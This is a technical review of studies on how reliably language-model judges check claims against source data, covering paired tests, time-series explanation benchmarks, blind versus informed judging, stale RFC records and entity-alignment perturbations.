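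Memory can also make a judge reject a claim that the data support. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested two small judges on claims paired with a source, using a prompt that told them to treat the source as correct. The 14-billion-parameter Phi4 accepted 99% of true new facts but only 30% of legitimate updates to facts it already held. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted 65% and 40%, respectively. A good test therefore includes cases where a change to the data makes a false claim true, because a judge can't pass those by rejecting more claims.

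### Scoring both halves of a pair

A judge that ignores the data gets half of the verdicts in these pairs right, which can look like partial success. Paired scoring gives credit only when both verdicts in a pair are right, so that judge scores 0%, and one that guesses at random for each verdict scores 25% on average. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed this kind of scoring for groups of slightly altered test items.

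A paired score needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy. If a judge gets 80% of individual verdicts right, its paired score can be anywhere from 60%, if no pair contains two mistakes, to 80%, if every pair with one mistake also contains a second. If mistakes are independent and equally common in both halves of the pairs, the expected score is 64%. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out which paired scores are possible at a given accuracy, so testers can tell whether a model is unusually consistent or just accurate.

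Counting changed verdicts is a looser measure, and it requires two numbers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines "invariance" as the share of verdicts that stay the same after a harmless edit, and "sensitivity" as the share that change after a meaningful edit. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1. Both judges are useless, but each has an average score of 0.5.

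Sensitivity and invariance also depend on the pass mark the tester sets. If a judge gives scores out of 100, moving the pass mark can raise its sensitivity and lower its invariance without making it better at the task. To account for this, Chen and colleagues compared seven judges at pass marks that kept invariance at 0.90 or above. Invariance was 0.945, but sensitivity was only 0.319. The judges were assessing whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and the edits changed wording such as "may improve", so these rates don't transfer directly to numerical claims.

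Low sensitivity can also come from bad test items. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had one small model write medical answers that met or violated a grading criterion, and another judge them. The verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, but they accept that some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts write label-changing edits by hand, because automating them usually requires a model that can already do the task. Edits to numerical claims are easier to automate. For a percentage change, a few lines of code can work out whether the edited claim is true.

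### Error size and unchanged controls

A single detection rate depends heavily on how large the errors are, so a detection curve plots the share of claims that the judge flags against the size of the error. For a true rise of 66.67%, the tester might use claims of 66.7%, 67.0%, 70.0%, 80.0% and 667%, which are off by 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 20% and 900% of the true value.

A verifier that allows for rounding would accept the first version and reject the others, so its curve is a step. A word-overlap metric gives a flat line, because every version differs from the true one by a single word. A judge that estimates roughly might miss the 5% error and catch the 20% one, and a judge that checks only whether a figure is plausible might flag only 667%. The curve should start with correct claims, where the share flagged is the false positive rate. A judge that flags 30% of correct claims and 40% of those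 with large errors hardly detects errors.

Larger errors often change more digits, so a tester should vary error size and the number of changed digits separately. Changing 66.7% to 66.9% or 96.7% alters one digit in each case, but the first error is about 0.35% and the second about 45%. The tester can also keep the claim at 66.7% and change the third-quarter figure to 91, 100 or 140, which makes the true rise 64.8%, 50% or 7.1%. This lets the tester plot detection rate against error size using a single sentence, while the claim stays the same and gives no cue.

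Judges sometimes give different verdicts on an identical item, so the tester also has to run unaltered items several times. In tests with Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, reordering the grading criteria changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts on chat answers, while rerunning the same items unaltered changed 4.0%. Without the repeats, the tester would have attributed all 15.9% to the new order.

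Hassell and colleagues also found that detection depends on which model makes the changes. GPT-5.6 Luna judged answers to school maths problems with 96% to 97% accuracy, but detected only 41% of the degraded versions when Qwen 3.8 Max had written them and 55% when Kimi K3 had. The tool's degradations aren't limited to wrong numbers, so these detection rates don't measure number checking.

Sample size also matters. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on ten items from each of three benchmarks, so one verdict could move a result by ten percentage points. The judges often did worst when only spacing or indentation had changed. A tester who edits a number in a table should therefore keep the layout fixed, or a reaction to the layout could be mistaken for a reaction to the number.

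### What passing a test can't prove

Gardner and colleagues say that tests like these have only "negative predictive power". If a judge accepts the same claim before and after the third-quarter figure changes, it didn't use that figure correctly. It may have read the wrong column, miscalculated, or not used the table at all. A simpler claim, such as "third-quarter sales were 90", can help narrow down the cause. If the judge detects the change there but not in the percentage claim, it can probably find the cell, and the error is more likely to be in the arithmetic.

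Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A judge that rejects every altered claim might be doing the full calculation, or it might be estimating closely enough to catch the errors in the test. Its written explanation can't establish which, since GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the made-up dates that swayed its choices.

Real judges may not fit any single column of the response table. When Xu and Gao moved the cue their fine-tuned models relied on, accuracy collapsed, but at most 8.4% of the affected answers followed the cue. A test that counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed the models' reliance on it. A judge could also do the calculation for a table with four cells but fall back on matching for one with four hundred. The test tables should therefore be about as large and messy as the ones the judge will grade.

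## Judges of time-series explanations

*TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges of short explanations of time series. The judges saw the whole series and no reference answer, so a judge that scored well could have done so by checking the numbers. The researchers conclude that models are much more reliable at judging explanations than at writing them. Their results support this for one or two of the six models, but much of the gap between judging and writing could come from guessing and from clues in the candidates' wording.

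### Three explanations for each series

A program generated 500 artificial series of 100 to 500 values, 50 for each of ten types of question. Some questions are about a single event, such as a spike or a seasonal drop. Others are about a lasting change in the average or in volatility (how widely the values vary), trends, the order of events or the overall shape. The program also filled in templates to make three candidate answers for each series. The correct one uses the true statistics, the partially correct one has its figures shifted at random by up to 15%, and the incorrect one might put the event in the wrong place or include a statement that it didn't happen.

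In one series, the value jumps from 16.17 at step 34 to 89.20 at step 35, a rise of about 451.6%, and then drops back. The z-score in the candidates is how many standard deviations a value is from the average.

| Label | Location | Rise | z-score | Some of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 451.51% | 4.02 | "a clear anomaly", "indicating statistical significance" |
| Partially correct | 35 | 470.4% | 3.45 | "an anomaly" |
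| Incorrect | about 40 | 349.93% | – | "A comprehensive review of the series suggests no statistically significant anomaly" |

Each model did four tasks. In generation, it wrote an explanation, and a human annotator checked it against the series and gave it one of the three labels. In ranking, it chose the best of the three candidates, shown in random order. In scoring, it saw one candidate alone and labelled it. In anomaly detection, it listed the location of every anomaly in each of 100 other series. Each of these series contained one to ten anomalies, and a location counted as correct if it was within two steps of the true one.

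| | Qwen 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Ranking | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Scoring | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Number of anomalies | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Location of anomalies (F1) | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

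The first four rows show the share of items each model got right. F1 combines the share of reported anomalies that are real with the share of real anomalies that the model reports. Models tended to report too many anomalies. For example, Qwen found all nine anomalies in one series but also reported two false ones.

Every model ranked explanations better than it wrote them, and Sivalingam and colleagues describe the gap as consistent across query types and model families. Their most striking case is volatility. No model wrote a correct explanation for more than 4% of the volatility series, yet the models picked the correct candidate more often than chance.

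### What a judge can score without checking

A model has almost no chance of writing the right percentage by luck, but a judge that guesses gets a third of the rankings right. Suppose a judge knows the best candidate for a share k of the series and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k)/3,

so k = (3A − 1)/2. For Qwen this gives 76%, which is still twice its generation score. For Claude 3 Haiku it gives about 12%, well below the 31% of explanations it wrote correctly. On scoring, where guessing also gives a third, Haiku's k is about 3%, and Llama does worse than guessing.

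Random guessing among all three candidates is probably too low a baseline, because the incorrect one often contradicts the other two. A judge might rule it out and still not know which of the others has the exact figures.

| | Ranking | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that guesses | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Judge that recognises the incorrect candidate but can't tell exact figures from shifted ones | 0.50 | 0.67 |
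| Judge that checks every figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only Qwen clearly beats the middle row on both tasks. If every judge could rule out the incorrect candidate, the share of series on which it identified the best one without guessing would be 2A − 1. That share is 34% for Gemma 4 31B and 12% for Gemma 3 12B, close to their generation scores of 36% and 13%. For Llama and Haiku it is zero or less. Qwen (68% judging, 38% generation) and DeepSeek (48% judging, 30% generation) still judge better than they write. This is an inference from average scores, and counting how often each judge chose the shifted candidate would test it.

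The results for spikes fit this explanation. Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct explanation for 98% of the spikes but picked the correct candidate for only 50%, and DeepSeek wrote 94% correctly but picked 54%. With 50 series per type, sampling error could easily shift a score by 10 points, but it can't explain a difference of 48. Both models could evidently find a spike and work out its size, but they seem not to have done so when choosing between figures like 451.51% and 470.4%. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an earlier example of the same failure, in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged its own answer. Generation beats ranking in seven of the 60 combinations of model and query type in TSQueryBench.

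Haiku's scoring accuracy is close to 0.33 on many query types, which is what a judge would get by giving every candidate the same label. Haiku may have done this, though that too is only an inference. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in other models. The researchers asked four specialised question-answering systems whether a series contained an anomaly, without giving them the series. Three systems answered "normal" every time and the fourth answered "anomalous" every time, so they still got 46% to 54% right.

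Strict grading of the generated explanations may also widen the gap. For shifts in the average, 88% of Qwen's explanations were correct, compared with none from the much larger Gemma 4 31B and at most 8% from each of the other four models. Sivalingam and colleagues attribute this largely to format, since models whose explanations followed the rubric's layout did much better. In a volatility example, Qwen's explanation correctly described a drop in variability, but it was graded incorrect because it placed the change at step 34 instead of step 45 and gave no standard deviations. A judge doesn't have to select which statistics to report, because the candidate explanations already contain them.

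Sivalingam and colleagues included anomaly detection because they think a model must read the series accurately to judge reliably. But Qwen, the best judge, was worse at locating anomalies than Haiku, the worst at ranking. Across the six models, the rank correlation between ranking accuracy and anomaly-detection F1 is only about 0.26. Six models are too few to prove much, and locating anomalies is only one way of reading a series, but a stronger correlation would have been better evidence that the judges were using the data.

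### Clues in the candidates

The program used separate templates for each label, so the wording gives judges clues unrelated to the series. Incorrect candidates tend to be wordy and hedged, like the "comprehensive review" in the spike example, while candidates with the other two labels state their findings directly. In that example, only the correct candidate calls the anomaly "clear" and mentions statistical significance. If such phrases recur throughout the benchmark, a simple classifier could identify all three labels from the wording alone.

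In ranking, a judge can also compare the candidates with each other. Two of the three place the spike at step 35 and one places it at about 40, so a majority vote eliminates the incorrect one. In the printed volatility example, two candidates report a change at step 45 and the third reports no change. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, warn that measured verification ability depends on the choice of false answers, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". An incorrect candidate that disagrees with the other two is closer to the easy case.

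Sometimes a judge can also reject the shifted candidate by arithmetic alone. One example concerns a structural break, a lasting jump in the average. The correct candidate says that the average rose from 9.97 to about 20.0, an increase of 100.62%. The partially correct one has it going from "8.66 to 21.37, roughly 109.69%". But

(21.37 − 8.66)/8.66 ≈ 1.468,

which is a rise of 146.8%. The correct candidate's figures do agree with each other, since going from 9.97 to 20.0 is a rise of 100.6%. A judge with no access to the series could therefore choose correctly between the two. Qwen gave both the right label, but that doesn't show whether it looked at the data.

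The contradiction arises because the program shifted the three figures by different amounts, about −13%, +7% and +9%. Suppose the true rise is from 10 to 20, and the program shifts each figure independently by a random amount, with all values from −15% to +15% equally likely. The stated percentage would then be within one percentage point of the one implied by the averages only about 3% of the time, so nearly all such candidates would contain a contradiction. This check does not work on the spike example, where the percentage rise and the z-score don't determine each other, or on the volatility example, which gives two unrelated standard deviations.

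Random shifts can also be too small to matter. In the volatility example, the program changed one standard deviation from 7.17 to 7.0, a 2.4% difference that many readers would accept in an approximate figure. It also changed the other from 3.25 to 3.7, or 14%, so the label is still fair. But if a candidate contained only one figure and the shifts were evenly spread, about one in fifteen shifts would be smaller than 1%. A judge that sensibly accepted those candidates as correct would be marked wrong.

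Three controls would show how much the clues contribute to a judge's score: a judge that ranks the candidates without the series, a text-only classifier, and errors that are consistent with the rest of the candidate's text. If Qwen still scored close to 84% without the series, its original score would be almost no evidence of checking. If the partially correct candidate above gave the rise as 146.8%, its error would be self-consistent, and a judge would need the series to detect it. Using the same template for exact and shifted figures would also remove most of the difference in wording.

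The blind test would need to compare individual verdicts as well as averages, because averages alone can make a system look as though it ignored the data. When Chen and colleagues tested ChatTS on questions about patterns, removing the series changed 30.5% of its answers. Its accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 59.2%, because nearly as many answers became correct as became incorrect.

Sivalingam and colleagues acknowledge that all their series are synthetic and that a single annotator graded the generated explanations. They also acknowledge that they didn't study the effect of the prompt or check whether the judges still favored candidates in certain positions. Their list of limitations omits clues in the candidates' wording or arithmetic, which seem to me the most serious problem with reading these scores as evidence of verification.

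### The first version and longer series

The first version of the paper covered three models and seven query types. Where the two versions overlap, the ranking scores are unchanged but the generation scores differ sharply. Most likely, either the models wrote their explanations differently or the annotator graded them differently. Either way, the size of the gap between ranking and generation scores depends heavily on the generation scores, which are less stable.

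The first version also breaks results down by the length of the series. Sivalingam and colleagues see the fairly steady ranking scores as a sign of robustness, but a judge that relied on the candidates' text would also have steady scores, because the candidates don't get longer with the series. Llama became much worse at locating anomalies as the series grew from 100 to 500 values, with its F1 falling from 0.41 to 0.21, yet its ranking accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Qwen's ranking accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.77, which fits better with it sometimes checking the series, though its anomaly detection did not get worse with length.

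Qwen's scores in the first version also vary by query type in a way that suggests it used a mix of strategies. It labelled 96% of the spike candidates correctly and wrote correct explanations of spikes 94% of the time, so it may have been checking the candidates. On volatility, it labelled 72% correctly despite never writing a correct explanation. A judge that recognised only the incorrect candidates would score 67% on average, and with 150 candidates the difference is within sampling error.

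### Is judging easier than generating?

There is good evidence that models can recognise some facts before they can recall them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tests throughout training showed that the models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were similarly better at verifying than producing real stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers when the facts were neither too obscure nor too well covered. When the researchers trained the open models on an updated fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct.

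To confirm that the standard deviation before step 45 is 7.17, a judge has to calculate it, as a writer would, rather than recognise it as a known fact. Judging may well be easier than writing when the hard part is finding the change, because the candidate explanation already gives step 45. But there is little reason to expect a judge that can't calculate a standard deviation to know whether 7.17 or 7.0 is right.

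Research on other tasks is mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that studies usually find verification easier than generation, but cites a contrary result on test oracles, the rules that determine whether software has passed a test. Models were better at writing these rules than at telling which ones were correct. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that judging and generating can fail on the same queries. A judge preferred the better of two responses 87.7% of the time when the model could improve its own answer unaided, but 72.2% when it needed user feedback. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges do well precisely where they can't produce the answer.

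*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap in the opposite direction. Nine reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, each solved at least 94.7% of a set of maths problems. The models then graded solutions that had the right final answer but flawed reasoning, such as a missing essential step. GPT-5 noticed a flaw in 51.6% of these solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, in 83.4%. People given a simpler set of the problems showed a much smaller gap, solving 80.8% and noticing 74.5% of the flaws.

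The models often worked out the answer themselves and checked that the solution's answer matched. To test whether the verdicts depended on this answer, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal representation of the correct answer in four open models with that of a wrong one. This reversed more than half of the mistaken approvals in each model. When a solution's final answer was wrong, each of the nine original models rejected it at least 97.4% of the time.

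That is fairly reassuring for judges of numerical claims, since they often need to catch a wrong final figure. But a judge that calculated the percentage and checked nothing else would accept an explanation with the right percentage and the wrong averages behind it. The maths problems don't test this directly, because their flaws were mostly missing or disordered steps, not altered figures.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared answering and judging across 11 models and 21 tasks. Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to be better judges. On individual questions, the link was weak after controlling for whether the judged answer was correct. On average, the judges accepted 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were correct. Giving each judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation between answering and judging by an average of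 0.35. Providing the judge's own answer might help a model like Gemma 4 31B, which calculated the size of spikes almost perfectly but apparently didn't do the calculation when judging. It would not help a model that gets the calculation wrong.

### Newer judges and errors made by models

TSQueryBench's errors come from templates, and errors made by a capable model may be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers are less likely to detect errors from stronger generators. TSQueryBench's scores could therefore be too high as a guide to current practice, but they could also be too low, because newer judges are much stronger than most of the six it tested.

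The best recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check explanations written by two specialised time-series models. The judge split each explanation into claims and labelled each one supported, contradicted or impossible to verify from the series. A human annotator who couldn't see the judge's labels agreed with it on 95.8% of 240 claims. Only about half of the claims in the full set were supported, so a judge that approved everything would have done badly. The claims also came from models instead of templates, so their wording is less likely to contain simple clues to the correct label.

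Agreement was lower, at 89%, when the judge assessed whether an explanation's reasoning was valid. In one explanation, a model correctly gave the ranges of two series as 14 and 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger. A judge can find that kind of error without seeing the series. The prompt also allowed the judge to use derived diagnostics such as trend and periodicity, so the 95.8% may not measure its ability to work from raw values alone.

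Yao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSage-EV*, report even higher agreement for a judge of longer reports on real data, such as climate and financial statistics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with a human on whether reports were faithful to their evidence in 98.4% of 300 cases. But this figure is less impressive than it looks. Both studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

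κ = (p − e)/(1 − e),

where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. Yao and colleagues' kappa of 0.917 implies that e was about 0.81, so most of their cases must have had the same label. For the claims that GPT-5.6 Sol checked, kappa was 0.920 and e was only about 0.48. The two judges therefore did about equally well after allowing for chance, and the reports also draw on documents, so they are a less direct test of checking numbers.

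Newer models may improve most on the query types that require calculation. *Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation* (Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 18 tasks and found that accuracy fell sharply when they had to extract values or calculate within a specified part of a series. Checking a change in volatility requires this kind of calculation for the values before the change and again for those after. Reasoning models did better on the complex tasks, though they were tested on answering questions rather than judging. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) doesn't rely on the judge's arithmetic. It has a model extract claims about averages, standard deviations and extremes, then compares them with values calculated in advance.

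None of this shows how a strong judge responds when the series changes and the claim stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran that kind of test on the question-answering systems but not on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one version, they replaced the series in questions comparing two or more series and worked out the new correct answers. Where the answer had changed, the four systems gave the new one 45% to 67% of the time and the old one 16% to 27% of the time. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the 240 claims again with different series would show how many of its verdicts depend on the data.

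## What changes when the judge cannot see the data

The most direct way to find out whether a judge uses its source data is to run it on the same claims with and without them. Kumar and colleagues call these two versions the informed judge and the blind judge. The benefit of the data is

gain = balanced accuracy (informed) − balanced accuracy (blind).

The gain in balanced accuracy is half the rise in recall plus half the fall in the false positive rate, and one can improve while the other worsens. On FRANK, a set of news summaries with human labels for each sentence, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.769. The gain of about 0.20 came entirely from fewer false alarms. Recall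 fell, so measuring recall alone would suggest that the article had made the judge worse.

A gain near zero has two possible explanations. If both scores are near 0.5, the judge isn't using the data. If both are high, the judge can answer from memory or from the wording of the claims, as hypothesis-only baselines do in language inference, and the data can add little. A blind score of 0.9, for instance, limits the gain to 0.1. Results on HaluEval, a set of correct and fabricated outputs, fall in between. Adding the source raised balanced accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries and from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue. The judge evidently caught some errors from the text alone, but even with the source it missed many that the source could have exposed. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge can't use long sources well. Similarly, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa,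 Yamada and colleagues (2026) found that models' scores on 1,913 Japanese claims dropped when the models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

The gain also depends on what else the blind judge is given. On HaluEval's question-answering items, the judge scored 0.852 with the source, 0.645 with only the question and answer, and 0.790 with only the answer. The source therefore adds 0.21 or 0.06, depending on which blind score is the baseline. The blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers when given the question and 20% without it, perhaps because it compared them with a wrong answer of its own. This explanation is uncertain because the two blind prompts also differed in wording. A judge of company results might have the same problem if it were given the company's name but not its accounts.

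### Three judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets, covering question answering, summaries, translation, instruction following and arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the judging, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. In the main tests, the blind and informed prompts differed only in the block containing the source.

The clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, which collects claims from eleven datasets with human labels for whether a document supports them. On 1,100 of these claims, the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the document it scored 0.19 below the worst judge that had it. Gemini improved with the documents on all eleven datasets, and its false positive rate fell from 43% to 15%. Together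 with its balanced accuracy, this implies that its recall on unsupported claims rose from about 58% to 74%, so it still missed about a quarter of them when it had the document.

In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. The blind judge found nothing wrong with this in three attempts. The informed judge pointed out that one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, which required finding a number but not calculating anything.

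That example is from RAGTruth, where people marked the errors in assistants' answers. Results on this dataset are less certain because they depend on deciding whether a judge's written complaint refers to the marked error. When a small language model made that decision, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the share fell from 95% to 92%. This rule gives a judge credit for quoting the faulty passage even if its complaint is about something else, which favours a blind judge that quotes a lot. LLM-AggreFact avoids the problem because the judge only has to say whether each claim is supported.

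The size of the gain also depended on where the evidence for an error was. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the text. Showing the judge the source raised recall by an average of 21 points when all the evidence was outside the text, but lowered it by an average of 10 points when none was. Part of that drop came from translation out of English, where seeing the original lowered recall by 7 to 11 points. For numerical claims, the effect of hiding the data therefore depends on the mix of errors, because a judge without the data can reject a claim whose figures contradict each other but not a false claim whose figures are consistent.

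They also gave the judge the wrong source, taken from another item of the same kind. Its recall rose from 61% to 76%, but false positives rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was reporting more errors, and some of them happened to be real. With the right source, recall was 92% and there were 7.5 false positives. A rise in recall therefore doesn't prove that a judge is using its data. A test with tables could control for this by also giving the judge another company's table.

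Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 37 predictions with 83 separately scored parts. They tested 81 parts; 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the broad predictions about blind and informed judges held, but attempts to use information theory to predict the gain on individual items failed. The researchers recorded the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the predictions were made. But the researchers reported many failures, which makes it less likely that they selected only the favourable results.

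### Excerpts, references and a smaller model

If a judge needs the source, showing it only the relevant part would take less compute. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

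The 98% of recall that the judge kept is weaker evidence for short excerpts than it seems, because the judge also kept 94% when it saw everything except those sentences, though its false positives nearly tripled. A judge that can't find support for a claim tends to flag it, so it will flag most of the errors even when it sees the wrong part of the source. The better evidence for short excerpts is that they barely increased false positives.

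Short excerpts may also work less well for numerical claims that depend on several figures. For a claim like "third-quarter sales were 90", the sentence with the most similar wording probably contains the figure the judge needs. But a claim about growth over five years requires two figures that may be far apart, and a claim about a total may require a whole column. A retrieval method that looks for similar wording could easily miss some of these figures. The RAGTruth result doesn't settle this, because the researchers didn't report it separately for calculated claims.

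Adding a correct reference summary next to the article did much more harm than cutting the source. On FRANK, the judge's precision, the share of its complaints that were justified, was 54.4% without the article and 73.9% with it. Adding the reference lowered precision to 57.9%, which removed 16 of the 19.5 points gained from the article. The reference also raised recall from 84% to 93%, but it raised the false positive rate from 31% to 70%.

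On HaluEval questions with a single correct answer, however, the judge scored higher with only the reference (0.919) than with only the source (0.852). For numerical claims, a reference could help or hurt, depending on what it contains. The judge can compare a claim directly with a reference that is just "66.7%", but if the reference is a paragraph about the company's results, the judge may object to correct figures that the paragraph omits.

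Kumar and colleagues also built a checker that doesn't use a generative model. It uses a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to build a graph linking each claim to supporting or conflicting sentences. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph checker caught 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the informed LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false positives. It failed on HaluEval summaries, where it flagged 96% of the fabricated ones and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Kumar and colleagues attribute this failure to the checker treating paraphrases as unsupported.

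The graph succeeds on RAGTruth without calculating anything, so a judge can evidently reach about 92% recall on those answers without arithmetic. The judge may still do some arithmetic, but its RAGTruth score isn't evidence that it checks numbers.

### Acting on a blind judge's feedback

Many systems send a judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the text and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or keyword. Two small open models revised 1,080 of their own responses after receiving different kinds of feedback.

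| Feedback | Constraints passed | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | – | – |
| Blind judge | 70% | 90 | 331 |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 98 | 56 |
| Informed judge | 88% | – | – |
| Exact list of failed constraints | 90% | – | – |

The blind judge's reports didn't help the models fix more constraints than they fixed unaided, and led them to break six times as many. Of the 331 constraints they broke, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as unmet, and the rest were side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of blind feedback reduced the share passed from 85% to 68%.

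This blind judge was at an unusual disadvantage because it saw only the response, not the instruction. When it also saw the user's request with the constraints removed, the pass rate still fell by 8 points on the subset. Replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 also produced a loss, so the harm isn't specific to one judge. In numerical text, a judge that can't see the accounts may object to a correct revenue figure, and the writer may then replace it with a wrong one.

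### When a record contradicts the documents

A judge can have all the information it needs and still rely on the wrong part. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols. Newer RFCs often replace older ones, and the publisher keeps a record of the replacements. The judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force on a given date. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited document and a newer one, sometimes with a line from the publisher's record.

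With a correct record, the four judges in the main study each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 replaced documents. A program that looked up the cited document in the record would catch all 48, so these scores show little about what the judges add. The researchers then deleted half the links from the record, which left 24 replaced documents wrongly listed as "in force". The lookup catches none of these 24, but a judge could still notice the replacement from the two texts.

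| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Same line, labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Lookup | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and usually passed the answer without comment. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the links. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, hardly helped. Gemini had caught 23 of the same 24 errors from the texts alone, so with the record it was clearly disregarding evidence it could use, although trusting an official record isn't unreasonable when nothing suggests that the record is incomplete.

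A warning led three judges to catch most of the errors they had started missing, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 answers citing documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these when given only the texts, none when given the damaged record, and 8 when the warning was added. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two against each other for each answer.

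Even when the judges caught replacements from the texts, they may have relied partly on similarity. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, and each judge caught between 29 and 33 of these. In the other 15, Gemma caught 2, Claude 7, Gemini 11 and GPT-5.5 13. The false alarms about updated documents also occurred only when the titles were nearly identical. Similarity is useful evidence here because documents that replace others usually repeat much of the old abstract. It would be less useful for a contract amendment that looks nothing like the original.

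The study does include a simple numerical comparison. For each replaced document, the researchers also asked about a date before the replacement existed, which made the same citation correct. Given both texts, Claude wrongly flagged 3 of these 48 answers and the other three judges flagged none. In an earlier pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 43 of 48, so its 42 catches came mostly from objecting to old documents. The four main judges were apparently comparing dates, which is much easier than calculating a percentage change.

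An appendix compares seven judges with a lookup on Indian rooftop-solar rules. With half the links missing, Claude Opus 4.5 caught every error that the lookup did and 14 more, while Llama 3.1 8B caught no additional errors and missed 15 that the lookup caught. However, the answer key was unreliable, as human reviewers disagreed with it on 18 of 60 candidate cases. The researchers dropped those cases and treat the remaining results as descriptive only.

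Financial data often include something like a status line, such as a cell marked "reconciled" or a column of growth rates calculated earlier. If a company restates its third-quarter sales from 90 to 95 but leaves the growth column at 66.7%, a judge may accept the old percentage because it matches the column. None of these studies tested this, but it would be easy to test by changing the sales figures and leaving the growth column alone.

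### Hiding names and removing evidence

To learn which parts of a source a judge uses, researchers have to change the parts separately rather than show or hide the whole source. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) did this for entity alignment, which means deciding whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, such as the same film or disease. Three judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7) scored matches from 0 to 10 before and after the researchers hid the names, removed identifiers, or removed 30% or 50% of the other evidence.

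In the biomedical data, hiding the names reduced the score by more than 2 points for 18% to 69% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt. Removing identifiers or up to half of the evidence caused a drop that large for at most 7% of pairs. In general databases such as Wikidata, hiding names had a large effect on at most 16% of pairs, and removing half the evidence lowered the average score by at most 0.7 points.

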